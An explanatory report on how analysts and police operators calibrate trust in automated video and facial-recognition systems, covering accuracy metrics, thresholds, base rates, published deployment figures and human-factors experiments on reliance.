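# How Analysts' Trust in Automated Video Analysis Responds to Accuracy and Model Currency

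## What does automated video analysis do, and what does it mean to trust it?

Automated video analysis uses software to find people, vehicles, faces or events in moving or still images and mark them for a person to interpret. Armed forces run it on drone video, intelligence agencies on satellite images, and police forces and security firms on camera feeds. That person may be an analyst, who interprets images for a military, intelligence or police body, or an operator, who watches live cameras or alerts. The software's usefulness depends largely on how much the analyst or operator believes the marks, because accurate marks add nothing if they are ignored and acting on inaccurate ones does harm.

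### Who watches, and why they need help

A drone sends back full-motion video, continuous footage that analysts watch live or review later. They report what is there and what it is doing, for example, that a truck has stopped at a compound, three people have got out, and one has gone up to the roof. Most of the footage shows nothing of the kind, but somebody still has to watch it. According to *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026), drones were producing footage faster than analysts could get through it by 2017, when the Pentagon began Project Maven to mark objects in such video automatically. Shelby Pierson is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US body that interprets satellite pictures and maps.

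Satellite pictures usually come as separate stills, often of places the analyst has looked at many times before. The analyst then reports what has changed, such as a new building, an empty hangar, or a launcher that was not there last week. The detail needed depends on who is asking. Pierson explains that "tank" or "truck" is often enough for an intelligence report, while somebody choosing targets may have to tell a T-72 tank from a T-90. Pierson also writes that today's sensors produce more data in a day than the entire Cold War effort processed in a year, and NGA expects, on its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* page, that such data could triple within five to ten years. Both want more automation, and Pierson's essay openly argues for it, but the growth in volume is hard to doubt. Even so, Pierson writes, US analysts still do much of the scanning by hand.

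Security operators watch a bank of screens or a queue of alerts, and must notice an intruder, a fight or an abandoned bag in time to send someone. Live face recognition narrows the job to checking whether anyone walking past a camera is on a list of people the police want to find. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in a year. According to the force's public log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), cameras outside Tottenham Court Road station picked up an estimated 55,970 faces in six and a half hours on 23 April 2026, a little over two a second. The list had 17,905 entries, which makes about a billion possible pairings of a passing face with a listed one, and the software raised fourteen alerts.

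### One detection, from frame to decision

Suppose a drone is filming a road. The software passes a frame of the video through a model, typically a neural network that engineers have trained on many images in which people had drawn boxes around the trucks. The model outputs a set of rectangles, each with a label ("truck") and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. One frame may produce hundreds of these candidates, most with scores near zero. The software merges duplicates, drops those that score below a set threshold, and draws the rest on the analyst's screen. Each rectangle on the screen is called a detection. The analyst looks at the image inside the rectangle, perhaps rewinds the video, and then reports a truck, keeps watching or moves on.

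After finding a face, face recognition software must also identify whose it is. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, the official guidance for police forces in England and Wales, describes the process. Officers compile a watch list of reference images, and a camera captures the people walking by. The software finds each face, turns its features into a set of numbers (a template), compares that template with those on the list, and gives each comparison a similarity score. A score that reaches the threshold produces an alert, which trained staff review before anyone acts. Immigration Enforcement's *IE Facial Recognition Policy*, which governs UK immigration officers' use of the same technology, calls this last step "adjudication", in which an officer assesses the alert and decides whether to engage with the person.

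A confidence score is easy to misread. A score of 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance of being right only if somebody has checked that about 80 per cent of detections with that score are right, on images like the ones now coming in. A similarity score is even less like a probability. The College of Policing describes it as a measure of how alike two sets of features are. Yet in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) wrote of a score "indicating the required likelihood of a positive match". A high similarity score does not always mean that a match is likely, because different people, such as twins, can look very alike. Pierson finds that intelligence analysts have only limited doctrine on how to handle confidence scores.

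### What the threshold does

The person who reads the alerts often has no say in setting the threshold. In policing, the force sets it, and the College of Policing tells chief officers to put a target false alert rate into written policy. Every deployment in the Metropolitan Police log from January to August 2026 used the same minimum setting, 0.64.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. In a hypothetical example, software searches 10,000 tiles of satellite imagery, 20 of which contain a missile launcher.

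| Threshold | Launchers marked | Launchers missed | Empty tiles marked | Share of marks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 17 | 3 | 100 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 19 | 1 | 500 | 4% |

Every row uses the same model. Lowering the threshold raises recall (the share of launchers found) and lowers precision (the share of marks that are right). No threshold eliminates both missed launchers and wrong marks. Only a better model or better pictures could do that.

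Rarity does much of the damage. Let *b* be the share of tiles that hold a launcher (the base rate), *h* the share of launchers that the software marks, and *f* the share of empty tiles that it marks by mistake. Then

$$\text{share of marks that are right} = \frac{bh}{bh + (1-b)f}$$

In the middle row, *b* is 0.002, *h* is 0.85 and *f* is 0.01, and about 15 per cent of the marks are right. If the same software ran at the same threshold in a region where one tile in five holds a launcher, with *h* and *f* unchanged, about 96 per cent of the marks would be right. An analyst who moved from the second region to the first would think the tool had broken.

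Designers tend to set thresholds low because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study from human-factors research (the field that examines how people work with machines), calls the usual result a "cry-wolf" effect, in which false alarms pile up, especially where real events are rare, and operators start to ignore the system. It cites work by Sorkin and Woods from 1985, in which person and machine together could outperform the person alone only when false alarms were fairly infrequent. A low threshold can therefore lead to the misses it was meant to prevent, because an analyst who has dismissed thirty false alarms in a row may also dismiss the alert for a real launcher.

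### Trust, and what people do with it

Most researchers in this field start from the definition in *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which describes trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. The agent may be a person or a machine. An analyst who trusts a tool is willing to depend on it while knowing that its output could be wrong. Reliance is what the analyst then does with the output. Lee and See separate trust from reliance because many other things affect whether someone uses a tool. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or doubt it but use it because the workload leaves no choice.

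A police stop near London Bridge station in February 2024 shows how much people's trust in an alert can differ from how they act on it. Face recognition had matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to his brother's entry on the watch list. As Holgate and Farbey recount it, the officers doubted that they had the right man but still questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. A questionnaire might have recorded low trust in the alert, even though the officers acted much as if they believed it.

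Reliance covers two habits. An operator who turns to the screen because an alarm has sounded shows compliance, and one who stops watching because no alarm has sounded shows reliance in the narrow sense. Compliance ought to depend on how often alerts are right, and narrow reliance on how often the absence of an alert is right. Raising the threshold improves the first rate and worsens the second. At 0.3 in the table, a mark is nearly always wrong, but only one of the 9,481 unmarked tiles contains a launcher. At 0.8, more than half the marks are right, but the 9,978 unmarked tiles contain eight launchers. A sensible analyst would double-check the marks at 0.3 and worry more about the unmarked tiles at 0.8. Asking "how much do you trust the system?" doesn't separate compliance from narrow reliance.

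People can rely on automation too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper on how people use automation, called these errors misuse and disuse, and the terms are still used. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. They say false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because whoever set the trade-off between false alarms and misses did not consider the base rate. Lee and See give an example of misuse in the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who left a faulty navigation system in charge for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and an example of disuse in paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. Automation bias, a term that recurs in studies of alerts, is a form of misuse in which someone accepts a machine's output without the checking that the evidence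 calls for. Parasuraman and Riley also described abuse, in which managers and designers automate a task without regard for how it affects the people who work with the automation. They held that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse by operators.

Lee and See propose calibrated trust as the remedy, meaning trust that matches what the tool can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. They add two refinements that matter a good deal for video. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability; an analyst who trusts a detector that is right six times in ten about as much as one that is right nine times in ten has poor resolution. Specificity is whether the analyst trusts the right part of the tool at the right time. The same software may be dependable on trucks in daylight and nearly useless on people seen through an infrared camera at night, and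 a single level of trust will then be wrong for both.

Calibrated trust has limits as a goal. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of US experts, cites conflicting results on whether calibrated trust alone improves joint performance. If the analyst and the software miss the same camouflaged vehicles, knowing when to defer to the software won't help find them. An analyst can also reasonably rely on a tool that performs worse than they do when it frees their attention for something more important. Trust that fits the tool is still worth having, but it has to be measured separately from the number of vehicles found.

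Lee and See group the information that trust is based on into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Accuracy falls only under performance. An analyst may still worry about a detector with a good record if they cannot see why it marked a particular shadow, or if they know that its makers built it for a different sensor. Reputation and gossip shape people's trust in each other before any direct contact, and Lee and See expected something similar with machines, though they acknowledged that very little research had tested this. Eighteen years later, the National Academies committee still listed the social and organisational side of trust among the gaps in the research.

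### How a tool goes out of date

Even well-calibrated trust can become misplaced as a model goes out of date. Model currency is how well a model's version and training data match the targets, sensors and conditions it is used on now. An organisation may be running an old model although the developer has released better ones, which Pierson blames on approval processes that freeze a model at sign-off. A new version may also have old training data. For example, a detector released last month may have been trained on pictures taken before an army changed its camouflage. The National Academies committee uses "concept drift" for situations that have moved away from those a system was trained on, and warns that such drift can damage trust.

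A face-recognition system can have a current model and still work from old reference data. The College of Policing's *Watchlist* guidance tells forces to load the list no more than 24 hours before a deployment. Police Professional's *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End* reports that the Metropolitan Police say they create their list within that limit and delete it afterwards. This keeps the names current, but the photographs can still be old, and the guidance notes that a face may have changed or aged significantly since the picture was taken. The list also varies in length. In the Metropolitan Police log, it had 14,874 entries in Croydon on 11 March 2026 and 18,749 in Kensington on 30 August, with the threshold at 0.64 on both days. Other things being equal, a longer list gives each passer-by more chances of resembling somebody on it, so the rate of false alarms can change without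 any change to the model.

An officer or analyst can't see any of this in the mark on the screen, which looks the same whether the model is new or five years old. So it is an open question whether trust follows accuracy at all, and what else affects it. Trust can follow accuracy only if people have some way to learn how accurate the tool is. Officers often discover a false alarm at a street camera within minutes, when the person they stopped produces a driving licence. Usually nobody notices a miss, and an analyst who reports a blurred shape as a truck may never find out what it was.

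## How is accuracy measured, and what do the reported figures leave out?

Testers score a detector by comparing its marks with ground truth, a record of what was in the images. People usually make that record by going through the images slowly and drawing boxes by hand. In intelligence work, the record may not be fully accurate. A blog post from DGI, a geospatial-intelligence conference, argues that intelligence work yields only the best available approximation of reality, and the labels come from the same kind of work. If the person labelling mistook a decoy for a launcher, a detector that makes the same mistake is counted as correct.

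### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Let *TP* be the number of correct marks, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of real objects that the software missed. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Precision helps a supervisor decide how much checking a mark needs before it goes into a report. Recall bears on the riskier decision of whether analysts can stop searching the unmarked pictures themselves. F1 combines both into one number, which is useful for ranking products, but it weights a miss and a false alarm equally. In the launcher search of the previous section, F1 is 0.57 at a threshold of 0.8, 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.07 at 0.3. A buyer who went by F1 would therefore pick the 0.8 threshold, which misses eight of the twenty launchers.

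None of these formulas counts the empty tiles that the software correctly left unmarked. Plain "accuracy", the share of all tiles classified correctly, includes them. If 20 of 10,000 tiles contained launchers, software that never marked anything would be 99.8 per cent accurate.

A detector also has to put its box in the right place. Testers measure this by intersection over union, the area that the predicted box *A* and the true box *B* share, divided by the area they cover together:

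$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Many tests count a detection as correct only if the software's box and the true box overlap by at least 0.5. Suppose a truck fills a box ten pixels square, and the software draws a box of the same size five pixels to the right. The boxes share 50 pixels and together cover 150, so the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33, and the test records both a false alarm and a missed truck. An analyst would see a truck with an off-center box around it. Overlap matters more to someone deciding whether to pass the software's coordinates to a weapon or another camera without a person correcting them first.

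Average precision takes the threshold out of the comparison. Testers sweep the threshold from high to low, plot precision *p* against recall *r*, and take the area under the curve. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of that area over the *K* kinds of object:

$$AP = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr \qquad mAP = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} AP_k$$

Engineers use mAP to choose between models before setting a threshold. It is a poor guide for the analyst, who sees the model's output at only one threshold. Because mAP averages across classes, it can also hide a bad failure on one of them. A model that scores 0.9 each on cars, trucks and buses but 0.3 on launchers has an mAP of 0.75.

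False alarms per hour, the number of false alarms divided by the hours of footage, may be the most useful figure for live monitoring, though it is also the crudest. A manager can use it to estimate how many cameras one operator can handle. Even half a false alarm per hour from each camera would interrupt an operator with sixty cameras every two minutes on average.

### Fifty thousand faces

Suppose 50,000 people walk past a face-recognition camera, and ten of them are on the watch list. The software recognises 90 per cent of listed people and raises a false alert for one in 5,000 unlisted people. It will raise nine correct alerts and about ten false ones, so only about 47 per cent of its alerts are right, even though 99.98 per cent of unlisted people pass without one. Someone who reads only the 99.98 per cent figure in a press release would think much better of the software than an officer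 who works through the nineteen alerts.

The invented rates are close to measured ones. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives results at several thresholds for the software that Essex Police use. The table applies the laboratory's rates for a list of 18,000 images to the same crowd.

| Threshold | Listed people recognised | False alert rate | Correct alerts in the crowd | False alerts in the crowd | Share of alerts that are right |
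|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 9.4 | 60 | 13% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 9.2 | 26 | 26% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 8.9 | 9 | 50% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | 8.7 | 2.5 | 78% |

Percentages with different denominators can mislead someone choosing a threshold. Essex Police asked Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, about lowering theirs from 55 to 51. *Equality impact assessment* (Ashby, Housego and Jennings, 2026) reports his reply that a 1.7 per cent gain in identifications was not necessarily worth a 0.23 per cent rise in false alarms. His advice was sound even though the first figure is about seven times the second, because the first is a percentage of the few listed people and the second is a percentage of everybody else. The 0.23 per cent appears to come from the laboratory's test with a list of 180,000 images, so for a list of 18,000 it falls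 to about 0.023 per cent. Even then, the lower threshold would produce eleven or twelve more false alerts in the crowd of 50,000 and 0.17 more correct ones, or nearly 70 extra false alerts for each extra person found.

The national guidance, the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), suggests a false alert rate of no more than one in 1,000 people passing, which is more than five times the laboratory's rate at threshold 55. At that limit, the same crowd would set off 50 false alerts, and with 90 per cent recall only 15 per cent of all alerts would be correct.

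### Thirty frames a second

In video, measured accuracy also depends on whether detections are counted per frame or per object. At 30 frames a second, a detector with 90 per cent recall per frame misses a truck in about three frames every second, so the box around it flickers on the screen. The detector will still find nearly every truck at some point, because a truck in view for ten seconds appears in 300 frames.

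A detector that finds 90 per cent of the trucks in each frame would find practically all of them over 30 frames if its misses were independent, because the chance of missing the same truck every time would be 0.1 to the power of 30. But neighbouring frames are almost identical, and whatever hides a truck in one, such as a tree, will probably hide it in the next. A detector could also reach 90 per cent by finding the same nine trucks out of ten in every frame, and its published recall would be the same. An analyst may think less of the first detector because its boxes blink on and off, even though it finds practically every truck at some point, and have no reason to doubt the second, which shows nine steady boxes and always misses the tenth truck.

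False alarms multiply in the same way. An hour of video has 108,000 frames, so software that wrongly marks one frame in 10,000 would produce about eleven false marks. Designers can suppress many of these by alerting the operator only when a mark persists for several frames, but the software may then miss somebody who crosses a gap quickly. A recall figure for video is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the testers counted frames, objects or events. The National Physical Laboratory counted each walk past the camera as one chance of recognition, combining all sightings from that walk.

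### From the test set to the street

Public test schemes for surveillance video mostly count events. The UK Home Office built i-LIDS, the Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems, around staged scenes such as people approaching a fence, vehicles parking where they should not and travellers leaving bags behind. An alarm counts as correct if it comes within a short window after the event begins. The score is a version of F1 with a weight, α, for recall:

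$$F = \frac{(1+\alpha) \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{recall} + \alpha \times \text{precision}}$$

The weight depends on the job, because a false alarm is a bigger problem when it alerts an operator than when it only makes a recorder save extra footage.

ActEV (Activities in Extended Video), which the US standards institute NIST began in 2018, covers a wider range of activities, such as a person getting into a car. Systems must identify when each activity starts and ends in long stretches of footage. NIST reports the share of activities missed at a given rate of false alarms, which is more informative than a single F1 score. But these rates can be high. One used in 2018 was 0.15 false alarms a minute for each kind of activity, or nine an hour. A system looking for a dozen kinds could therefore produce 108 false alarms an hour from one camera, more than a control room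 would tolerate.

A precision figure from staged footage doesn't carry over to a real fence, where intrusions are much rarer. If a test has ten intrusions an hour, and the software catches nine and raises one false alarm, its precision is 90 per cent. At the same hourly rate of false alarms, a fence with one intruder a month would get about 720 false alarms for each intruder. Recall and false alarms per hour are more likely to carry over, provided the site looks like the test footage.

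Test images of military targets have the same problem, and some are simulated. *Computer-on-Watch* (Angelides, 2019) reported about 90 per cent precision and recall for a vehicle detector on simulated overhead images, and added that researchers were still investigating how to transfer such models to real images. It also described a separate classifier that engineers trained on real photographs. More than a third of its examples were cars, a larger share than an analyst searching a desert will see.

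Limited testing can miss conditions that a system later meets in use, as happened with the Patriot air-defence system, which tracks radar returns rather than video. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) recounts that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army tested Patriot with tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. During the war there were tens of thousands of friendly flights, many with features absent from the tests. Patriot shot down two allied aircraft, and operators who had time to stop it did not, having learned in training to trust it.

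Police face recognition allows a more direct comparison, since two teams have tested Corsight's software for Essex Police at the same threshold of 55. The National Physical Laboratory measured a recall of 89 per cent. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that University of Cambridge researchers measured 50.7 per cent. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* says the Cambridge team sent 188 actors past cameras on marked police vans operating in Chelmsford.

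The laboratory instead replayed footage from five deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. Its 401 subjects were extras and police cadets, who walked past in bright sunshine under instructions not to look down at their phones. Their watch-list photographs were taken the same day. Even so, recall ranged from 84 per cent on one day in Oxford Street to 93 per cent on another at Piccadilly Circus, a wider spread than between ethnic groups or between men and women. Conditions clearly matter, though they may not account for the whole gap between 89 and 51 per cent. A wanted person with an old custody photograph and a hood would presumably be harder to recognise, so the Cambridge figure looks the safer guide to performance on the street. Ashby and colleagues nonetheless summarise both studies as finding "strong overall performance".

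The laboratory's false alert rate is less certain than its recall. At threshold 55, the laboratory recorded seven false alerts in about 4,000 walks, using a list ten times longer than the forces use. It divided that rate by ten to get one in 5,700. If the seven alerts were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between one in 2,800 and one in 14,000. But they came from only three people, so the uncertainty is larger.

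An average rate also hides differences in error rates between groups. At threshold 50, with the list of 180,000, Black women set off false alerts on 2.67 per cent of walks and white subjects on none. The laboratory judged the software not equitable at the same threshold with a list of 18,000. At threshold 55 it found no statistically significant difference, but one would have been hard to detect with only seven alerts.

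### The misses that nobody records

Precision in the field is fairly easy to estimate because users can check each alert. Recall is harder to estimate because it also requires counting misses, which usually go unnoticed. According to College of Policing guidance, a force can measure recall only by "seeding", putting known people, such as police staff, on a special list and having them walk past the camera. An army can do the same with its own vehicles on a range. Seeding measures recall for those people or vehicles on that day, but an enemy trying to hide may behave differently.

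Another method compares two independent searches. Suppose the software finds 40 vehicles in a set of images, an analyst working separately finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The software has found 24 of the analyst's 30, a recall of 80 per cent. If it does equally well on the rest, its 40 are 80 per cent of the total, so there are about 50 vehicles. Together the two found 46, so they both missed about four. The method assumes that the analyst's 30 are no easier to spot than the others. If good camouflage hides some vehicles from both the analyst and the software, the two lists will overlap heavily, and the method will underestimate the total and overstate the software's recall.

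### Per face or per alert

Police forces that publish accuracy figures usually give false alerts as a share of faces scanned. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) put the false alert rate at 0.0003 per cent of the more than three million faces scanned between September 2024 and September 2025. Ten people had set off false alerts. The statement did not give the share of alerts that were false. Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, put the year's alerts at 2,077, so about one alert in 200 was false.

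The force's public log for 2026 allows the same calculation for a later period. From 6 January to 16 October, its entries total about 4.65 million faces, about 2,880 alerts and 17 false alerts. In Essex, Ashby and colleagues report four false alerts and 350 positive ones from nearly 2.6 million faces. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), from a group that campaigns against the technology, reports that the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London railway stations and got a single alert, which was wrong.

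| Force and period | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False, per face | False, per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, Sept 2024 to Sept 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Metropolitan Police, Jan to Oct 2026 | about 4.65 million | about 2,880 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.6% |
| Essex Police, Aug 2024 to Feb 2026 | 2.59 million | about 350 | 4 | 0.00015% | 1.1% |
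| British Transport Police pilot, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The transport police had the same rate of false alerts per face scanned as the Metropolitan Police did in 2025, but their only alert was false. One alert is too few to support any general rate, but the per-face figure doesn't show that the pilot found nobody. Passers-by may reasonably care about the per-face rate, which is their own chance of setting off a false alert. An officer deciding how far to believe an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are false.

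The Metropolitan Police now do well on both counts, but they did not always. Thompson (2019) reported in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that University of Essex researchers found only eight correct matches out of 42 in six of the force's early trials. The force disputed the findings. According to deployment records cited by the South West Londoner, 87.5 per cent of alerts were false in 2020 and 0.56 per cent in 2025.

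These results are far better than the worked example, in which half the alerts were wrong. This is partly because more listed people passed London's cameras, which produced roughly one correct alert for every 1,600 faces. The bigger reason is that only about one face in 270,000 caused a false alert, a rate some fifty times lower than the National Physical Laboratory found for a list of similar length. That comparison is loose because the Metropolitan Police use another company's software. But Essex use the software that the laboratory tested, and they had four false alerts in 2.59 million faces, when the laboratory's rates imply about 45 even for a list of only 1,800. The numbers of faces may be inflated if cameras count the same person twice. The laboratory's list also had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white faces, which a real list may not have. Without a common way of counting, nobody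 can tell how much of the gap is due to better performance.

Some figures in the logs are also uncertain. In 2026 the Metropolitan Police classed about fifty alerts as "true" but "unconfirmed", presumably because officers never established who the person was. If all fifty were wrong, the share of alerts that were false would rise from 0.6 to 2.3 per cent. The logs also contain clerical errors. One row lists seven alerts but classes none of them as true or false. Another gives the rate for one false alert among 12,308 faces as 0.00008 per cent, which is a hundred times too low, an error that is easy to miss because per-face rates are so small.

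Totals also don't show whom the software misidentifies. The BBC reported that eight of the ten false alerts in the 2025 report involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds. The force said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, but even a small sample can show a significant imbalance. If a quarter of the people passing the cameras had been Black and everyone had faced the same risk of a false alert, eight or more out of ten would occur by chance about once in 2,400 samples. A proper test would require data on who walked past the cameras and who was on the watchlist.

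### What reaches the analyst

Few people who use these tools see a table of recall and false alert rates. They may instead see a figure as a score beside a detection box, a line from a test report, or a label on a finished product.

Test reports tend to be written for the people who buy or approve a system. Razin and Alexander argue that each audience needs its own evidence, and that operators mainly need to understand what a system is for and when they can expect it to work. Test results can also be applied to the wrong product. Essex Police once said they would set their threshold at "0.6 or above" to keep false alerts equal across ethnic groups, but Biometric Update traced the number to tests of NEC's software, which Essex did not use. A score of 0.6 from one company's model is not necessarily equivalent to a score of 60 from another's.

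Much less information is public for military video. NGA says on its AI web page that Maven's models have improved "to meet or exceed human" performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects, but it gives no numbers. Journalists have reported figures of about 60 per cent for Maven and about 80 per cent for people, but these could be precision, recall or another measure. According to GovCIO Media's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development*, a pilot scheme for approving models is meant to set common standards for accuracy, precision and location errors.

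NGA also labels what its machines produce. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, speaking as the agency's director, said that a template with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) now goes around every such product, Breaking Defense reported. No human takes part in making or sending these products. Whitworth thought NGA was the first US intelligence agency to use such a label routinely and, according to ExecutiveGov, said that the president, the defence secretary and combatant commanders need to understand it. A commander who sees the label can tell that no analyst has looked at the picture. But the words Whitworth quoted include no error rate and would be the same for models of very different quality, so the commander must estimate the error rate from experience or guess.

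### Does a score of 0.8 mean 80 per cent?

Often it does not. To find out, testers sort detections into groups by score and compare each group's average score with the share that turned out to be right. If 200 detections average 0.85 and only 130 are right, the model is overconfident there by 20 percentage points. The expected calibration error averages such gaps over all the groups, weighted by size:

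$$ECE = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl|\text{share right}_k - \text{average score}_k\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of detections and *n_k* the number in group *k*. Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern neural networks for classifying images were often overconfident, and that dividing a network's raw outputs by a single well-chosen number before converting them into scores removed much of the error. Choosing that number requires labelled images like those the model will be used on. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration tends to get worse as images become less like the training data, even when it was good initially.

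The police scores are out of 100, but they are not probabilities. Ashby and colleagues call the threshold "a configured confidence score between 1 and 100". In the crowd of 50,000, the National Physical Laboratory's rates imply that an alert scoring between 55 and 60 would be right about 4 per cent of the time, and one scoring 60 or more about 78 per cent of the time. Both estimates are based on only a few false alerts and would change with the crowd, but an officer who read a score of 58 as slightly better than even odds would still be far too confident in the alert.

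Even a perfectly calibrated score holds only for the mix of scenes used to check it. Of the two regions in the previous section, one had a launcher in every fifth tile and the other had one in every 500th. Suppose that detections scoring 0.8 are right 80 per cent of the time in the first region. If launchers and empty ground look the same in both regions, detections with that score will be right only about 3 per cent of the time in the second, although the software will still display 0.8 beside them.

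## How does trust respond to accuracy in controlled experiments?

In a laboratory, a researcher can decide in advance when an aid will be wrong. The researcher often simulates the detector by drawing boxes by hand or scripting a voice that announces a target, makes a tenth, a third or half of the detections false, and records what people do. If the researcher randomly assigns people to an aid that is 90 or 70 per cent accurate, any difference in trust between the groups beyond chance comes from the accuracy. Outside the laboratory, the unit with the better software may also have better analysts, which could also affect trust.

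Some researchers ask people how much they trust the aid. Others measure how often people agree with it, how often they change an answer to match it, or how long they spend checking, and these measures don't always match the questionnaire results. Some experiments define accuracy as the share of all the aid's answers that are right, and others define it as precision.

### Searching pictures with an imperfect aid

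In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) showed students at Cameron University slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army post. The students had to say whether each slide showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. At first the students believed the aid was reliable, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted it, even when it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might err increased both trust and reliance, even when the aid didn't deserve it.

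Explaining an aid's errors is therefore a risky way to repair trust. A searcher who learns that an aid mistakes tree shadows for people can dismiss each false alarm as a known flaw. That is reasonable if the aid is otherwise good, but the searcher could excuse a bad aid's errors in the same way.

Professional analysts also respond to accuracy, at least when told what it is. *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2007) tested twelve expert analysts from the Israeli Air Force on synthetic aperture radar images, which come from an aircraft's radar and look little like photographs. Each image held 10 to 18 objects, a mix of targets and distractors, and red rectangles marked the system's choices. The researchers told the analysts that 80, 50 or 33 per cent of the rectangles were right, and gave them twelve images at each level.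 For comparison, the analysts also worked through mirror images of the same scenes without rectangles.

| Stated precision | Targets marked, no aid | Targets marked, with aid | Distractors marked, no aid | Distractors marked, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% | 71% | 18% | 27% |
| 50% | 69% | 69% | 24% | 23% |
| 33% | 66% | 52% | 26% | 21% |

With the 80 per cent aid the analysts marked more of everything, and with the 33 per cent aid they marked less of everything. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, separates two possible reasons for such a change. Let *H* be the share of targets marked and *F* the share of distractors marked, and let *z* convert each share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Then

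$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

Sensitivity, *d′*, is how well someone tells targets from distractors. The criterion, *c*, is how much evidence they need before calling something a target. Calculated from the average rates in the table, *c* fell from 0.37 to 0.03 with the 80 per cent aid, rose from 0.12 to 0.38 with the 33 per cent aid, and hardly changed with the 50 per cent aid. Setter and colleagues found no significant effect of the aid's reliability on *d′*.

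The stated accuracy changed how willing the analysts were to call a target, but did not measurably improve their ability to recognise one. This is a little disappointing for the 80 per cent aid, because the analysts could have combined the information in its rectangles with their own judgement. With twelve people and twelve images at each level, though, a modest gain could have gone unnoticed. With the 33 per cent aid, the analysts found fewer real targets than they did alone. The rates don't show whether they were only dismissing correct rectangles or had also become more cautious about objects outside them.

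Setter and colleagues suggest that the same habit could be put to better use if the aid gave a separate confidence level for each object. Analysts would then relax their criterion for likely targets and tighten it for doubtful ones, gaining hits without adding as many false alarms. This works only if the confidence levels are calibrated for the images being analyzed.

Accuracy doesn't always affect trust in the aid itself. In a mine-detection experiment, people received advice from both a machine and a human, and the researchers varied the machine's false alarm rate between groups. The groups trusted the machine about equally, but people whose machine had the lower false alarm rate trusted their human teammate more and grew more confident in themselves as the experiment went on.

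### Stated accuracy and experienced accuracy

The Israeli analysts moved on to a new image after marking each one, so they had little besides the stated accuracy figure by which to judge the system. At work, an analyst may have a test report, a record of the system's past successes and failures, or both, and the two may conflict.

Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach separated the effects of stated and observed accuracy in 2019. They asked crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay, to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Each worker made a prediction, saw a model's prediction, and could then revise their own. Workers were more inclined to follow the model when its stated or observed accuracy was higher, and the effect of the stated accuracy depended on the accuracy they later observed. A good test report can thus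 raise users' initial trust in a model, but they will revise that trust if they see results. Nobody's career or safety depended on these predictions, and crowd workers have no professional reputation to protect by disagreeing with a machine.

Telling people how reliable an aid is seems to help most where results are hard to see. In a simulated combat task, 24 people had to tell friend from enemy with an aid whose reliability varied, and the researchers disclosed the reliability to only half of them. That half adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately. People who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief and reliance were not correlated. A person can therefore accept that an aid is 80 per cent reliable without using that figure to decide what to do.

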